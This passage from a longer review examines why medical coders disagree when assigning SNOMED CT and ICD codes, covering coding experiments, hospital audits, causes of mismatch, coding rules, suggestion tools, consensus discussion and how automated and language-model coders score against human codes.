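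Longer text makes that decision harder. The English passages in ASSESS CT had about a dozen relevant phrases each, and annotators had to find them before coding them. Del-Pinto and colleagues chose diagnosis lists because they wanted to test coding, not the ability to spot diagnoses in a narrative. But a longer passage can also make an abbreviation clearer, and the rheumatologists had no surrounding text to help them.

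Coders who can combine codes can express the same meaning in several ways. The ASSESS CT guidelines give the example of "complicated fracture of the third rib", for which SNOMED CT has no single code. One annotator could list "complicated", "fracture of bone" and "bone structure of third rib", while another could list "complicated fracture of bone" and "bone structure of third rib". Both sets cover the whole phrase, but they share only one of the four codes. Annotators were supposed to prefer the shorter set, but to use it they had to find the code "complicated fracture of bone". Andrews and colleagues gave the companies even more freedom by allowing post-coordination, whereas Del-Pinto and colleagues told their coders to use ready-made concepts whenever possible.

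The coders' backgrounds probably matter too, though the evidence is weaker. The rheumatologists coded letters from their own specialty, while the ASSESS CT annotators coded passages from ten fields of medicine. But the three companies coded professionally and still agreed less than the rheumatologists. Each company may have had its own conventions, which would make its coding internally consistent without bringing it closer to the others'.

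None of these experiments varied the length of the text, the number of concepts or the coders' background on its own, so we can't tell how much each one contributes to the coders' disagreement.

### Different concepts or different codes

The experts may have disagreed because they understood the words differently, or because they understood them the same way but chose different codes to express the meaning.

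Schulz's examples from the English passages include both. One annotator coded "lymphoma" as a disease and the other as the abnormal tissue that a pathologist would see. They probably had the same illness in mind, but SNOMED CT has separate concepts for the disease and the tissue. For "significant bleeding", one annotator used the code for "significant" and the other the code for "severe", while the experts who wrote the reference standard chose "moderate". They all seem to have disagreed about how much bleeding the writer meant.

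Chiang and colleagues' experiment provides some evidence that searching for a code causes disagreement by itself. The same physicians used two browsers to search the same vocabulary, and their rate of full agreement differed by nine percentage points between the browsers. A browser can easily affect which code a physician finds first, but it is unlikely to affect what the physician understands by a diagnosis.

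The best evidence that experts share the concepts comes from Del-Pinto and colleagues. They had a panel agree on the correct codes for a subset of lines and then rate each coder's work. The panel judged 98% of one coder's code sets and 97% of the other's to be good or acceptable. A code set was "good" if it captured the findings appropriately and "acceptable" if it conveyed the main clinical intent, even if some codes were missing, too broad or wrong.

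On average, the coders matched the panel's own choice exactly on 78% of lines. The panel rated 85% of their code sets as good, including every exact match, so about 7% differed from the panel's choice but still captured the meaning well. Another 12% were only acceptable, meaning they conveyed the main point but were imperfect in some way, and 2% or 3% were not acceptable. Roughly a third of the codes that differed from the panel's choice were therefore good alternatives, and more than half were only acceptable.

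However, the panel was not independent of the coders. Its four rheumatologists included both original coders, and the panel could see the codes they had chosen. A general physician from outside the hospital decided only when the others could not agree. The coders therefore helped to set the standard for their own work and to judge it, which probably raised both the 78% and the 98%.

The panel also rated codes from a commercial program, whose maker had no coder on the panel, and found 88% of them good or acceptable. So the high ratings were not just due to coders defending their own choices. But the ten-point gap between the program and the rheumatologists could reflect better coding, a more favourable panel, or both.

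The selection of lines probably also raised agreement. The panel began with 130 lines and dropped 27, because they did not describe a diagnosis or other clinical finding or because they were too vague to code, such as one that read only "Allergy". Experts are especially likely to differ over vague lines, so agreement would be lower in a full set of letters.

Two coders could also both be rated "acceptable" without sharing a concept, because the panel compared each coder's codes with the text and not with the other coder's. For example, the panel accepted the general code "tenosynovitis", an inflammation around a tendon, for a line that specified which tendon. A second coder who recorded the exact tendon would also have been rated acceptable, although the two codes would describe different groups of patients. Whether this difference matters depends on what the codes are for. Del-Pinto and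 colleagues point out that a search for one subtype of rheumatoid arthritis needs more specific codes than a search for any kind of arthritis.

Two other studies had similar findings about mismatches. Osborne and colleagues' annotators resolved about 40% of their disagreements on review. *SNOMED CT coding variation and grouping for other findings* (2008) examined findings written on forms where the same wording had received two different SNOMED CT descriptions. In 45% of these pairs, the descriptions belonged to the same concept or to two concepts related in the hierarchy, and in the other 55% they belonged to unrelated concepts.

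In all three studies, roughly a third to a half of the mismatches involved codes that were close in meaning or that people accepted as equivalent. This estimate is imprecise because the studies measured different things and closeness in the hierarchy is only a rough guide to meaning.

The remaining disagreements are too common to dismiss as a matter of code choice. The independent ophthalmologist in the eye study counted codes as matching whenever they meant the same thing, and still found full agreement on only 44% of concepts. Because that reviewer had not done the coding, the result is more trustworthy in this respect than the rheumatology panel's 98%. Some physicians in the eye study may have been choosing between imperfect codes, but even where the vocabulary had a good match, full agreement was at most 64%.

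The ASSESS CT ratings also suggest that people can choose the same code without understanding it in quite the same way. Alpha for English fell sharply when the annotators also had to agree on how fully a code covered the phrase. Miñarro-Giménez and colleagues thought the annotators might have understood the concepts differently, and suggested adding written definitions. Part of the drop may also have occurred because the team filled in "partial coverage" whenever an annotator entered a code but forgot the rating.

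The evidence suggests that coders share concepts for short diagnoses in their own specialty, with some differences in precision. The evidence is much weaker for research questions and words of degree such as "significant", where trained people may be recording different meanings.

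## Audits of codes assigned in routine hospital work

In everyday work, coders read whole charts instead of prepared passages and face deadlines, and the hospital's income may depend on their choices. Auditors check this work by reading a sample of the charts and comparing what they find with the codes on file.

In a recoding audit, a second coder codes the chart under the same rules, and the result is an agreement rate. In a chart review, nurses or other clinicians look for particular conditions in the chart. Researchers treat these findings as the reference standard and report the codes' sensitivity (the share of patients with a condition who have its code), positive predictive value (the share of patients with the code who have the condition) and specificity (the share of patients without the condition who lack the code).

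### Main diagnoses in emergency departments

Peng, Eastwood and colleagues (2018), in *Coding reliability and agreement of international classification of disease, 10th revision (ICD-10)*, audited a random 1% of visits to 11 emergency departments in Alberta, Canada, in late 2013. Each of the 1,636 records could hold up to ten codes, but the audit covered only the main diagnosis. Auditors and hospital coders chose the same three-character category for 86.5% of visits and the same four-character code for 82.2%.

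Agreement at four characters ranged from 57.9% to 93.4% across the departments. It was 91.1% in Calgary, where an experienced coordinator audited every chart, and 68.6% in Edmonton, where students did the first audit and experienced coordinators then checked their work. Charts in the rest of the province were audited the same way as in Edmonton, but agreement there was 79.1%, so the students' inexperience probably does not fully explain Edmonton's lower agreement.

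A nurse and a coding specialist sorted the mismatches. In 23.6% of them, the two coders had used different codes for the same condition, such as "other chest pain" (R07.3) and "chest pain, unspecified" (R07.4). In another 20.9%, the conditions were similar and one code was often more specific. In 16.5% of the mismatches, or about 3% of all visits, the codes were for completely different conditions, such as an acute stress reaction and poisoning by a cold medicine.

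Hospital stays are harder to code because they produce more notes. Peng and colleagues cite an agreement rate of about 77% for the main diagnosis in Canadian inpatient records, comparing only the first three characters of each code. Coders also assign each diagnosis one of 14 types, such as "main", and agreement rises to about 85% if the comparison ignores the type. Some coders apparently recorded the same condition but disagreed about its role in the stay.

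### Conditions missing from the record

Secondary diagnoses are much less reliable. *Assessing the validity of ICD-10 administrative data in coding comorbidities* (2025) compared all the codes of inpatients at four Alberta hospitals with nurses' reviews of their charts. The nurses looked for 17 conditions that patients often have alongside their main illness. They reviewed the charts of 4,008 patients from 2003, 3,045 from 2015 and 9,024 in a "2022" group who left hospital between 2017 and 2022.

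| Measure | 2003 | 2015 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, range across conditions | 39.6–85.1% | 1.3–85.2% | 3.0–89.7% |
| Sensitivity for diabetes | 85.1% | 85.2% | 89.7% |
| Specificity, range across conditions | 97.8–99.8% | 98.1–99.9% | 97.5–100% |
| Positive predictive value for renal disease | 63.7% | 96.6% | 96.3% |
| Positive predictive value for paralysis | 59.6% | 29.0% | 6.7% |

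Coders seldom recorded a condition that the nurses could not find, but they often left out one that the nurses did find. Diabetes had the highest sensitivity in all three groups and was the only condition whose sensitivity did not tend to fall. Sensitivity for heart failure fell from 69% to 53%. Recorded codes for renal disease became much more trustworthy, while those for paralysis became almost useless.

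Coders increasingly missed hypertension, as well as dementia and chronic lung disease. In the 2022 group, 14.5% of patients had a hypertension code, and the nurses found hypertension in 36.6% of the patients without one. The codes therefore identified at most 32% of the patients who had hypertension. When the researchers added codes from hospital stays in the previous five years, the share of patients with a hypertension code rose to 26.6%. Hypertension seldom goes away, so coders had probably left out many cases that earlier coders had recorded.

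Some of these omissions follow the coding rules, so low sensitivity does not always mean that coders made mistakes. Canadian rules require coders to record diabetes whenever a doctor documents it, but allow them to record most other conditions only if those conditions meet certain criteria. A nurse reviewing the chart asks whether the patient has hypertension, while the coder has to decide whether it mattered enough to this hospital stay to be recorded.

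The study attributes the decline mainly to rising patient numbers and limited time for coding, although it did not measure workload. Electronic records have probably also given coders more to read. The later patients may also have had more illnesses to record, since 7.2% of the 2022 group died in hospital, compared with 2.6% of the 2003 group.

The effect of the omissions depends on how researchers use the codes. A model that predicted deaths in hospital from the coded conditions did almost as well as one that used the nurses' findings, but a researcher who used the same codes to count the patients with hypertension would miss most of them.

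### Finer categories

A systematic review of 32 studies found a similarly wide spread. The median accuracy of the main diagnosis was 80.3%, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 63.3% to 94.1%, as cited in *Symphony for Medical Coding* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2026). Differences in method probably account for part of this range. *Experimental Evaluation and Development of a Silver-Standard for the MIMIC-III Clinical Coding* (Searle, Ibrahim and Dobson, 2020) reports that the audits in the review used different reference sources, and that the people checking the codes ranged from qualified coders to lay people.

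The ICD also has codes for injuries and their external causes, such as a fall or a traffic accident. *Validity and reliability International Classification of Diseases-10 codes* (Paleczny, Osagie and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 27 studies of injury codes and found a mean sensitivity of 61.6% and a mean positive predictive value of 74.9%. Sensitivity ranged from 35.5% for self-harm to 96.0% for hand and wrist injuries. Cohen's kappa averaged 0.67 and ranged from 0.48 to 0.93.

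Coders agree less as the categories get narrower. In *Causes of injuries resulting in hospitalisation in Australia* (McKenzie, Enraght-Moony and colleagues, 2009), reviewers recoded 4,850 discharges from 50 hospitals without seeing the original codes. For most mechanisms, such as transport accidents or falls, the reviewers agreed with the hospital on the broad block of codes in over 90% of cases. Agreement was 74% on the three-character category and 67.6% on the complete code.

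Some drop in disagreement is expected at broader levels, because two codes that match completely also match at every broader level, so the size of the drop is more informative. In the Australian audit, 80% of the cases with different complete codes also differed in the three-character category, as did about 76% in Alberta's emergency departments. Most mismatches therefore involved more than the last digit, although neighbouring categories can still be close in meaning.

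### What a second reading cannot show

A recoding audit can miss errors that both coders share. Peng and colleagues give the example of abnormally low blood sodium, for which one study found that ICD-10 codes had a sensitivity of only 7.5%. Searle and colleagues explain that coders are generally not allowed to infer a diagnosis from a test result. If the doctor never wrote the diagnosis down, two careful coders would both leave it out.

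Nurses who review charts can catch some of these omissions, but they also disagree with one another. In the Alberta study, the kappas for agreement between nurses were above 0.80 for all 17 conditions in 2003 and 2015, and above 0.72 for 15 conditions in the 2022 group. The nurses relied on the same charts as the coders. If a doctor made the wrong diagnosis, or copied an old error into a new note, auditors could confirm the code even though the patient never had the disease.

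### Payment and national rules

Payment gives hospitals a reason to code some things more carefully than others. *Decomposing Error and Style in Automated Clinical Coding* (Shing, Moriarty and colleagues, 2026) cites research on Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people. Private Medicare plans receive more money for patients with more serious recorded diagnoses. The research found that their members had risk scores 6–16% higher than they would have had under traditional Medicare, where most payments do not depend directly on diagnoses. The higher scores could come from more complete records, exaggerated ones or both.

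Coding errors can lead hospitals to charge too little as well as too much. *Review reveals payment and coding errors*, a news report from HFMA, a British association for healthcare finance staff, describes an audit of almost 34,000 episodes and attendances in England in 2012/13. Average error rates were 8% for admitted patients, almost 10% for outpatients and 16% in accident and emergency. Hospitals undercharged by 0.3% for inpatients and 2.9% for emergency care, and overcharged by 1.4% for outpatients. The errors in inpatient bills were probably small or largely cancelled out, so an audit of the total payment alone would not have revealed them.

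National rules can also produce different codes from identical charts. The English and American rules for "likely" diagnoses are only two of several that Atolagbe, Romano and colleagues (2024), in *Coding rules for uncertain and "ruled out" diagnoses in ICD-10 and ICD-11*, compare. Suppose a patient with stomach pain leaves hospital with a suspected ulcer as the only explanation, and the coder can get no further information:

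| Rules | What the coder records |
|---|---|
| World Health Organization | The ulcer, if it is the main condition |
| United States, inpatients | The ulcer, whether or not it is the main condition |
| United States, outpatients | The pain |
| Canada | The ulcer, with the prefix Q for uncertainty |
| Australia | The ulcer, but usually the pain if the doctor suspects several conditions |
| England | The ulcer if it is "probable", the pain if it is "likely" |
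| South Africa and Thailand | The pain |

A specialist could estimate the chance that the patient has an ulcer, but medical knowledge can't settle whether a suspected ulcer should count as one, because that depends on what the codes are for. The American inpatient rule allows a hospital to be paid for investigating and treating a suspected disease as if the diagnosis were certain. The South African rule would better suit a researcher counting confirmed ulcers. Atolagbe and colleagues call the English distinction between "probable" and "likely" seemingly "inexplicable".

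Coding rules also differ between countries when doctors have ruled a disease out. The World Health Organization's classification has a code, Z03.4, for observation of a suspected heart attack that turns out not to be one. English coders record chest pain instead, and the American edition omits Z03.4.

ICD-11 lets coders label a diagnosis as "provisional" or "differential", so they can record both the suspected disease and the uncertainty. But its guide does not define either term and has no rule for uncertain diagnoses that are not the main condition, so coders could still disagree about when to use the labels.

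### Routine codes as labels for machines

Developers of automated coders often train and test them on codes that hospitals have filed. Many use MIMIC-III, a database of intensive care records from a Boston hospital, covering 2001 to 2012. If a note mentions hypertension but the hospital's coder left out the code, the record is in effect labelled "no hypertension". The machine learns from such records to leave out the code too, and if it includes the code during testing, the developers count a false positive.

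Searle and colleagues used software to find diagnoses in the discharge summaries and compared them with the codes on file. They estimated that some of the most common codes were missing from up to 35% of the records that should have had them. A PhD student and a qualified coder checked a sample of the extra codes the software found and marked about 88% correct. Searle and colleagues estimated that having two people recode the whole database would cost about $316,000 and take about 115 weeks, assuming five minutes per document. According to *Code Like Humans* (Motzfeldt, Edin and colleagues, 2025), a professional needs about half an hour for an average inpatient case, and at that pace the recoding would take more than 13 years.

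For *MDACE*, Cheng, Jafari and colleagues (2023) hired professional coders to recode 302 of the inpatient charts. The coders confirmed only 45% of the 5,250 original codes and added 1,044 others. A machine that reproduced their codes perfectly would therefore have an F-measure of 0.55 against the hospital's codes.

But the original coders may have been right about some of the other 55%. More than 37% of the stays had no surgical notes in the database, which accounts for a third of the unconfirmed codes. The coding rules had also changed. A machine tested on the original codes can therefore be marked wrong for missing an operation that does not appear in its input.

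The new codes are not a perfect standard either. On three test charts, the inpatient coders' first attempts had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.53, partly because they marked the same evidence in different places. Alpha rose to 0.97 after they reviewed their disagreements and a supervisor settled the rest. These coders could agree on a final version, but another team might have produced a different one.

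Results on these recoded charts have improved. In 2025, Motzfeldt and colleagues' system, which looks up codes in the ICD's index and rules as a human coder would, had an F-measure of 0.32 when choosing from all 70,000 or so American codes. Edin and colleagues, who work for the same company, Corti, tested its newer system, Symphony, in March 2026. They also used ACI-Bench, a set of outpatient notes based on simulated consultations:

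| System | Outpatient notes | Intensive care charts |
|---|---|---|
| Symphony | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, with coding tools | 0.59 | Not tested |
| GPT 5.4, without tools | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with coding tools | 0.45 | 0.52 |

Edin and colleagues point out that disagreement among human coders limits how well any system can score against a single set of codes. For the outpatient notes, that limit can be estimated from a study by Shing and colleagues, who compared the codes that two teams had given to 110 of the notes. On average, 73% of the codes used by either team were used by both, which corresponds to an F-measure of about 0.84. Symphony's 0.64 is well below this level of agreement between human teams.

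Part of the remaining gap comes from local habits about what to code. Shing and colleagues gave a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, a written description of each dataset's coding style, such as whether its coders recorded only the main complaint or every problem in the chart. On one set of outpatient records, this raised the F-measure from 0.29 to 0.55 without further training. Deliberately unsuitable instructions to code as much as possible lowered it to 0.14. A matching description did not help on inpatient records, perhaps because they had designed the descriptions for outpatient notes.

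Shing and colleagues also had two clinical coders audit the codes from both teams. The auditors judged 90% of one team's codes and 86% of the other's to be defensible, and removing the rest raised agreement only from 73% to 77%. The researchers conclude that the remaining disagreement is a matter of style.

That conclusion may be too strong, because the auditors judged only the codes each team had included, not those it had left out. In one example, both teams coded a patient's constipation, but only one recorded that the patient was quadriplegic. An auditor judged every assigned code defensible, but this does not show whether the other team was right to omit the quadriplegia.

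## Why coders disagreed and what made them agree more

To find out why coders chose different codes, Miñarro-Giménez and colleagues examined the English passages from ASSESS CT one text fragment at a time. They compared each annotator's codes with a reference standard that two coding experts had written, and assigned at least one cause to every mismatch.

Both annotators matched the experts' reference codes on 50 of the 231 fragments, only one did on 89, and neither did on 92. The annotators agreed with each other on 17 of those 92. On the other 75, about a third of all fragments, the first annotator, the second annotator and the experts each chose a different set of codes.

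### Five causes

The causes fell into five categories. The "anxious" example comes from Schulz, who worked on the same project:

| Cause | Times recorded | Words in the text | Competing readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human issues | 156 | "MVT qd" | Three cancer drugs daily, or a multivitamin daily |
| Gaps in the guidelines | 38 | "guided by the blood pressure" | A finding, or something to measure |
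| Ontology issues | 22 | "slight bleeding" | A small amount, or low severity |
| Interface terms | 22 | "anxious" | Anxiety, or worry |
| Language | 9 | "inside the artery" | The artery named earlier, or any artery |

"Human issues" covers very different kinds of annotator mistakes. Annotators mistyped codes, pasted the wrong ones or forgot the instruction to use as few codes as possible. One used three codes for a "qualitative drug screening of the urine", although SNOMED CT has a single concept for urine drug screening. One read "MVT", an abbreviation for a combination of cancer drugs, as a multivitamin. Other mistakes were failed searches. One annotator entered no code for the diabetes drug glibenclamide, which SNOMED CT lists under its American name, glyburide.

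Some disagreements arose because the guidelines did not cover a choice the annotators had to make. SNOMED CT separates findings, which are results, from observable entities, which are things a clinician can measure. In a sentence about adjusting an infusion to the patient's blood pressure, one annotator chose the finding and the other chose the observable entity. The researchers noticed only after the experiment that they had written no rule for this.

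Ontology issues come from how SNOMED CT divides up meanings. One example is the choice between malignant lymphoma as a disease and as a tissue change. Another is the "slight bleeding" near a heart valve. SNOMED CT treats "slight" as a magnitude and "mild" as a degree of severity, but a doctor who writes "slight bleeding" may not have specifically meant either one.

Interface terms are the everyday names that a search tool shows. The concept "worried" has the synonym "anxious cognitions", so an annotator who searches for "anxious" may find "worried" alongside "anxiety". The language category covers shortcuts in clinical writing. For example, one sentence described an aneurysm of the internal iliac that doctors treated "inside the artery", and the writer expected readers to know which artery was meant.

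Schulz lists "IV" under three of these problems. It is a guideline gap because one annotator coded the trochlear nerve, the fourth cranial nerve, and the other coded an examination of it. It is a language problem because "IV" can mean intravenous, the fourth nerve or type 4. It is also listed as a human error because one annotator chose the abductor hallucis, a muscle in the foot, while the other chose the abducens nerve, which matched the reference standard.

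### How far to trust the count

Human issues account for 63% of the 247 recorded causes. At least one annotator differed from the reference on 181 fragments, and a fragment could have several causes. If the researchers counted each cause no more than once per fragment, the other four categories affected at most 91 of the 181 fragments. Human issues were therefore the only recorded cause for at least 90 fragments, or about half.

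Nobody asked the annotators why they had chosen their codes, so the researchers had to guess why they disagreed, and carelessness may not be the main reason. The researchers say they could not divide "human issues" any further without making the causes more uncertain. The multivitamin error, for example, is label noise if the annotator was in a hurry and would correct it on a second look, but not if the annotator had never come across the abbreviation and so would leave it unchanged.

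The error count also depends on the reference standard, which was meant to use more precise codes than the annotators chose, so some "errors" may be defensible. The standard may also contain errors. The abducens is the sixth cranial nerve, so the experts and the second annotator both chose the wrong nerve, unless Schulz's slide misprints "VI" as "IV".

Coders who examined their own disagreements blamed carelessness less. The two coders in *Mapping the categories of the Swedish primary health care version of ICD-10* made some slips, such as overlooking "acute" in "acute otitis media", but they attributed most of their differences to ICD categories with unclear meanings and to the many closely related concepts in SNOMED CT. They may have judged themselves leniently, though they also knew what they had been thinking.

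Missing knowledge is easier to see when the coders come from different professions. In *Application of the International Classification of Health Interventions for coding interventions*, Mahomed-Asmail, Oosthuizen and colleagues (2025) matched 94 terms from hearing care to a draft World Health Organization classification. Two of the coders were audiologists and the third was a physiotherapist with long experience of the classification. All three chose the same code for 54.3% of the terms and agreed that another 8.5% had no suitable code. The two audiologists agreed on every term, so every disagreement was between them and the physiotherapist.

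One dispute was over whether a clinician "provides" or "installs" a remote microphone for a person with hearing loss. Audiologists know that the clinician hands it over, but a careful coder from another field could easily get this wrong. The audiologists agreed perfectly with each other, but when a fourth coder, who specialised in the classification, checked 40 of the terms, the coders gave the same code to only 15% of them.

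### What would have settled each case

Each of the five categories contains cases that need different remedies, so the categories are a poor guide to choosing one. A second look would have been enough to fix the typing errors and the three-code urine test. It would also have settled some cases that the researchers attributed to the ontology or to language, because the guidelines already covered them. For "former smoker", one annotator chose "ex-smoker" and the other combined "smoker" with "in the past", but the instruction to use as few codes as possible favoured "ex-smoker". The guidelines also told annotators to work out which artery a writer meant.

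Besides care, the annotators coding "MVT" and glibenclamide needed a colleague from the right specialty, more of the patient's record or a better search tool. The project's search tool found "chronic intractable pain" only if the annotator typed an asterisk before "intractable pain".

A new rule would have settled the blood pressure example, because either code is defensible and the annotators only needed to know which one the project preferred. A rule could also settle the lymphoma example by always favouring the disease over the tissue. But such rules remove only some of the disagreement. Miñarro-Giménez and colleagues point out that Andrews and colleagues had set preferences of this kind between SNOMED CT's hierarchies, and that the three companies still agreed on no more than a third of the questions.

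The annotators had no way to determine what "slight bleeding" meant. A rule to code "slight" as "mild" would make them agree, but only the doctor who wrote the note could say how much blood there was. The term "classic Hodgkin lymphoma" was clear, but SNOMED CT had no concept for it, so annotators had to choose a broader concept or guess at one of the narrower ones. Logical reasoning did not resolve any of the disagreements.

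The published totals can't be divided neatly into these groups. Nearly all of the 38 guideline gaps need a rule, but the 22 ontology issues include some that need more care, some that need a rule and some that neither would help. The 156 human issues include both carelessness and lack of knowledge, in unknown proportions.

### Writing rules between rounds

Vikström and colleagues tested whether rules help coders agree. Their two coders, a primary care doctor and a health informatics specialist, divided the 972 Swedish disease categories at random into three batches of about 325. Each coder matched every batch to SNOMED CT independently. After each of the first two batches, they compared their choices and agreed on new rules for the next one.

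The coders chose the same concept for 69% of the first batch and 83% of the third. Agreement across all three batches was 77%, which implies about 79% for the second. Agreement was significantly higher in both later batches than in the first, but the increase from the second to the third narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055). Vikström and colleagues doubted whether still more rules would have helped.

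Each batch contained new categories, so the coders could not have raised their agreement by remembering earlier answers. About one percentage point of the 14-point rise came from easier material. Some Swedish categories combine several ICD categories, and the coders agreed on 68% of these compared with 82% of the others. The combined categories made up 40% of the first batch and 34% of the last.

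The other 13 points could be due to the rules, to practice or to the coders' growing familiarity with each other's habits. The coders had written the rules themselves and knew what they meant, so someone who had only the written version might have agreed with them less often.

Some of the rules helped the coders understand the categories. For example, before deciding, they had to look at everything grouped under a Swedish category and at the broader and narrower concepts around each candidate in SNOMED CT. Other rules made the coders choose alike without teaching them anything new about the disease. SNOMED CT contained "limited" concepts, which came from classifications or administrative definitions, and many had exactly the same wording as an ICD category. A coder could reasonably have chosen one of these as the best match, but the rules banned them, so both coders looked elsewhere.

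Agreement was only 23% in the ICD chapter on factors that influence health and contact with health services, which covers reasons for a visit other than disease. One of its categories is "person consulting for explanation of investigation findings". SNOMED CT has separate concepts for persons, patients and contacts with health care, but the ICD category does not distinguish between them, so two coders could read it carefully and still pick different concepts.

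National rulebooks have the same two kinds of rule. Under CDC's *ICD 10 CM October 1 2026 FY27 Guidelines* (2026), American coders read "and" in a title as "and/or", so tuberculosis of the bones alone belongs under "tuberculosis of bones and joints". This rule clarifies the category. The Swedish classification has the same rule, but Vikström's coders set it aside because they wanted to match everything a title named. This left them unsure how to treat titles such as "blindness and low vision".

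Under the American rule for "with", if the classification links two conditions by that word, coders normally have to presume that one caused the other unless the record clearly states that they are unrelated. *Note from the Instructors* (McCall and Wilk, 2026) describes a recent ruling that applies this rule to dementia and hypothyroidism, an underactive thyroid. A coder who finds both in a chart lists the thyroid disorder first, as the underlying cause, even if no doctor has connected them. Coders who follow the ruling will agree with each other, but their agreement is not evidence that the thyroid disorder caused the patient's dementia.

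### Suggesting codes

Software can also steer coders towards the same choice by showing them what others have chosen. Varghese, Sandmann and Dugas tested this in *Web-Based Information Infrastructure Increases the Interrater Reliability of Medical Coders* (2018), using 602 items from medical forms. Half were free-text criteria for joining a clinical trial, and the rest were short entries on hospital quality forms. The coders used the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), a collection of vocabularies with more than three million concepts.

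The six coders, whom the paper calls medical experts, were final-year medical students who had never used the UMLS. Three coded the trial criteria and three the quality forms. They coded the first set of forms after a 15-minute introduction, without suggested codes. After an hour of individual training, they coded a second set, on similar diseases, with a tool that suggested codes from more than 300,000 items that earlier coders had processed. They could reject the suggestions.

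Krippendorff's alpha rose for both kinds of text:

| Items | Alpha before | Alpha after |
|---|---|---|
| Trial criteria, all | 0.19 | 0.43 |
| Every coder used a single code | 0.64 (20 of 142 items) | 0.78 (67 of 150 items) |
| At least one coder used several codes | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Quality forms, all | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Every coder used a single code | 0.72 (102 of 159 items) | 0.76 (116 of 151 items) |
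| At least one coder used several codes | 0.12 | 0.15 |

Agreement within each group of items changed fairly little. The main change was that the coders used a single code more often. If alpha within the two groups of trial criteria had stayed at 0.64 and 0.12, this shift alone would have raised overall alpha from 0.19 to about 0.35, which is about two-thirds of the improvement. The same calculation gives a similar share for the quality forms.

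Using fewer codes leaves less room for disagreement, but it can also lose detail. Before the training, one student used several codes for the criterion "written informed consent", while the other two agreed with each other. Afterwards, all three coded "informed written consent" with the single concept "informed consent", so their coding no longer recorded that the consent had to be in writing. Varghese and colleagues considered the single code sufficient for the purpose, and it probably was.

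In other cases, choosing one code over another loses no meaning. The UMLS has separate codes for "antidementia drug" and "antidementia agents", which mean the same thing to a doctor. To agree, coders only need to know which code other people use, and a suggestion tool can show them. However, the tool will spread a common mistake just as efficiently. Varghese and colleagues did not check whether the codes were correct, because they regarded consistency as the main problem.

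The experiment had no comparison group, so practice may have contributed to the gains. Students were also trained to prefer single codes, and the design can't separate the effect of that instruction from the effect of the tool. The result is weaker for the quality forms than for the trial criteria, because the before and after confidence intervals overlap.

Seeing an earlier answer can influence a second coder even more strongly. In *Real-World Applicability of Multiple International Terminology Systems in Oncology*, Jang, Park and colleagues (2026) mapped 3,472 terms from a Korean cancer centre to SNOMED CT and other vocabularies, using detailed rules for choosing among several valid expressions. For a diagnosis, mappers first looked for a concept that covered the tumour's behaviour, tissue type and site, and accepted less complete ones only in a fixed order. Two colleagues then reviewed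 each mapping. They objected to between 0.3% and 1.3% of the terms in four areas and found no major discrepancies in the other three.

These rates are far lower than in any of the experiments with independent coders, but the reviewers had a much easier task. They could see the first mapper's choice and only had to decide whether to accept it. In Del-Pinto and colleagues' study, the rheumatologists chose identical codes for 73% of lines, but the panel that reviewed their codes rejected only 2% or 3%. Jang and colleagues' result is similar to the panel's rejection rate. Their reviewers would probably have disagreed much more often if they had coded the terms from scratch.

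The few objections improved the rules. One concerned a tumour of the "liver, gallbladder, and bile ducts", which a mapper could code as one region or as three organs, so Jang and colleagues added a rule to use the shared broader concept whenever there is one.

### Talking it over

Discussion increases agreement the most. In *Visibility of Community Nursing Within an Administrative Health Classification System* (Block, Currie and colleagues, 2019), two nurses matched 187 community nursing tasks to the same draft classification that the audiologists used. Working alone, they agreed on 88 tasks, or 47%. They then discussed the other 99 and agreed on all of them.

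The nurses had to keep talking until they agreed, so the 100% does not measure agreement in the same sense as the 47%. If their mistakes were independent, 47% agreement would mean that each nurse was right about 69% of the time, by the earlier formula for coders with many codes to choose from. Both would be right on 47% of tasks, exactly one on 43%, and neither on 10%.

Suppose that whenever exactly one nurse was right, she persuaded the other. The final list would be about 90% correct. If they settled those cases by tossing a coin, it would be 69% correct, no better than either nurse's own list. If the more confident nurse always won those cases but was usually wrong, it would be less than 69% correct. Agreement after discussion would be 100% in all three scenarios, so we can't tell from it which one happened.

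To make the discussions informative, Block and colleagues had the nurses look up definitions and notes on what each code included, and senior researchers coached them after a first batch of ten tasks. This could have clarified some meanings, such as the difference between counselling, advising and emotional support. But the nurses judged only 42 of their 151 final matches to be equivalent in meaning. In another 100 the code was broader than the task, in nine it was narrower, and 36 tasks had no match. The nurses put the care of diabetic ulcers, surgical wounds and cancerous wounds under "other interventions on integumentary system, not elsewhere classified". They agreed fully on that code, though it specifies little more than care of the skin.

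Vikström and colleagues cite a mapping of parish nurses' notes in which the coders agreed on 58% of items at first, 68% after correcting errors, and 93% after discussion. About a quarter of the original disagreements were therefore slips, and another 60% were resolved only through discussion. Some of that 60% may have been misunderstandings that one coder could clear up for the other. In the rest, one coder may simply have given way.

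Rank may affect who gives way when coders settle a disagreement. In *Inter-rater reliability of AMSTAR is dependent on the pair of reviewers*, colleagues rated the quality of published research reviews and then resolved their differences, and the senior author was overruled less often than the others. She may have been right more often, or her colleagues may have been reluctant to contradict her. Block and colleagues left it to future research to study how social relationships influenced the nurses' choices.

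A better test is to have separate groups discuss the same items and compare their answers. The groups should move closer together if discussion brings out the meaning of an item, but stay as far apart as before if it only produces a compromise within each group. The evidence is mixed. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, a study of European research grants, cites earlier work in which panel discussions reduced disagreement among members without making the final scores more reliable.

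*Inter-rater reliability of stress signatures in exfoliated primary dentition* provides contrary evidence. Six researchers looked for lines left by stress in children's shed teeth. Chance-corrected agreement on whether a line was present was 0.28 among the six working individually and 0.56 between three pairs who had each reached a consensus. With so few raters, the confidence intervals overlap, and part of the gain may have come from pooling two opinions, which can cancel out individual errors even if the discussion clarifies nothing. Still, the pairs reached their answers separately, so agreement between them is better evidence of a shared concept than the nurses' 100%.

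Researchers with only one pair of coders can at least measure agreement before the coders talk. *Mapping the terminology of the early rescue chain*, a plan for matching emergency-care terms to ICD-11, calls for calculating alpha from the coders' original choices. If alpha is below 0.67, the team must re-examine its rules and give the coders more training. The coders also discuss their disagreements, and an outside expert decides any that remain, but these final codes don't change alpha.

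## How a formal ontology is meant to fix meaning

Rules and discussion change how coders choose. The makers of SNOMED CT have also tried to make the vocabulary less open to interpretation by writing the meanings of concepts as axioms in a description logic. Description logics are formal languages that leave out much of ordinary logic so that software can reason quickly about hundreds of thousands of concepts.

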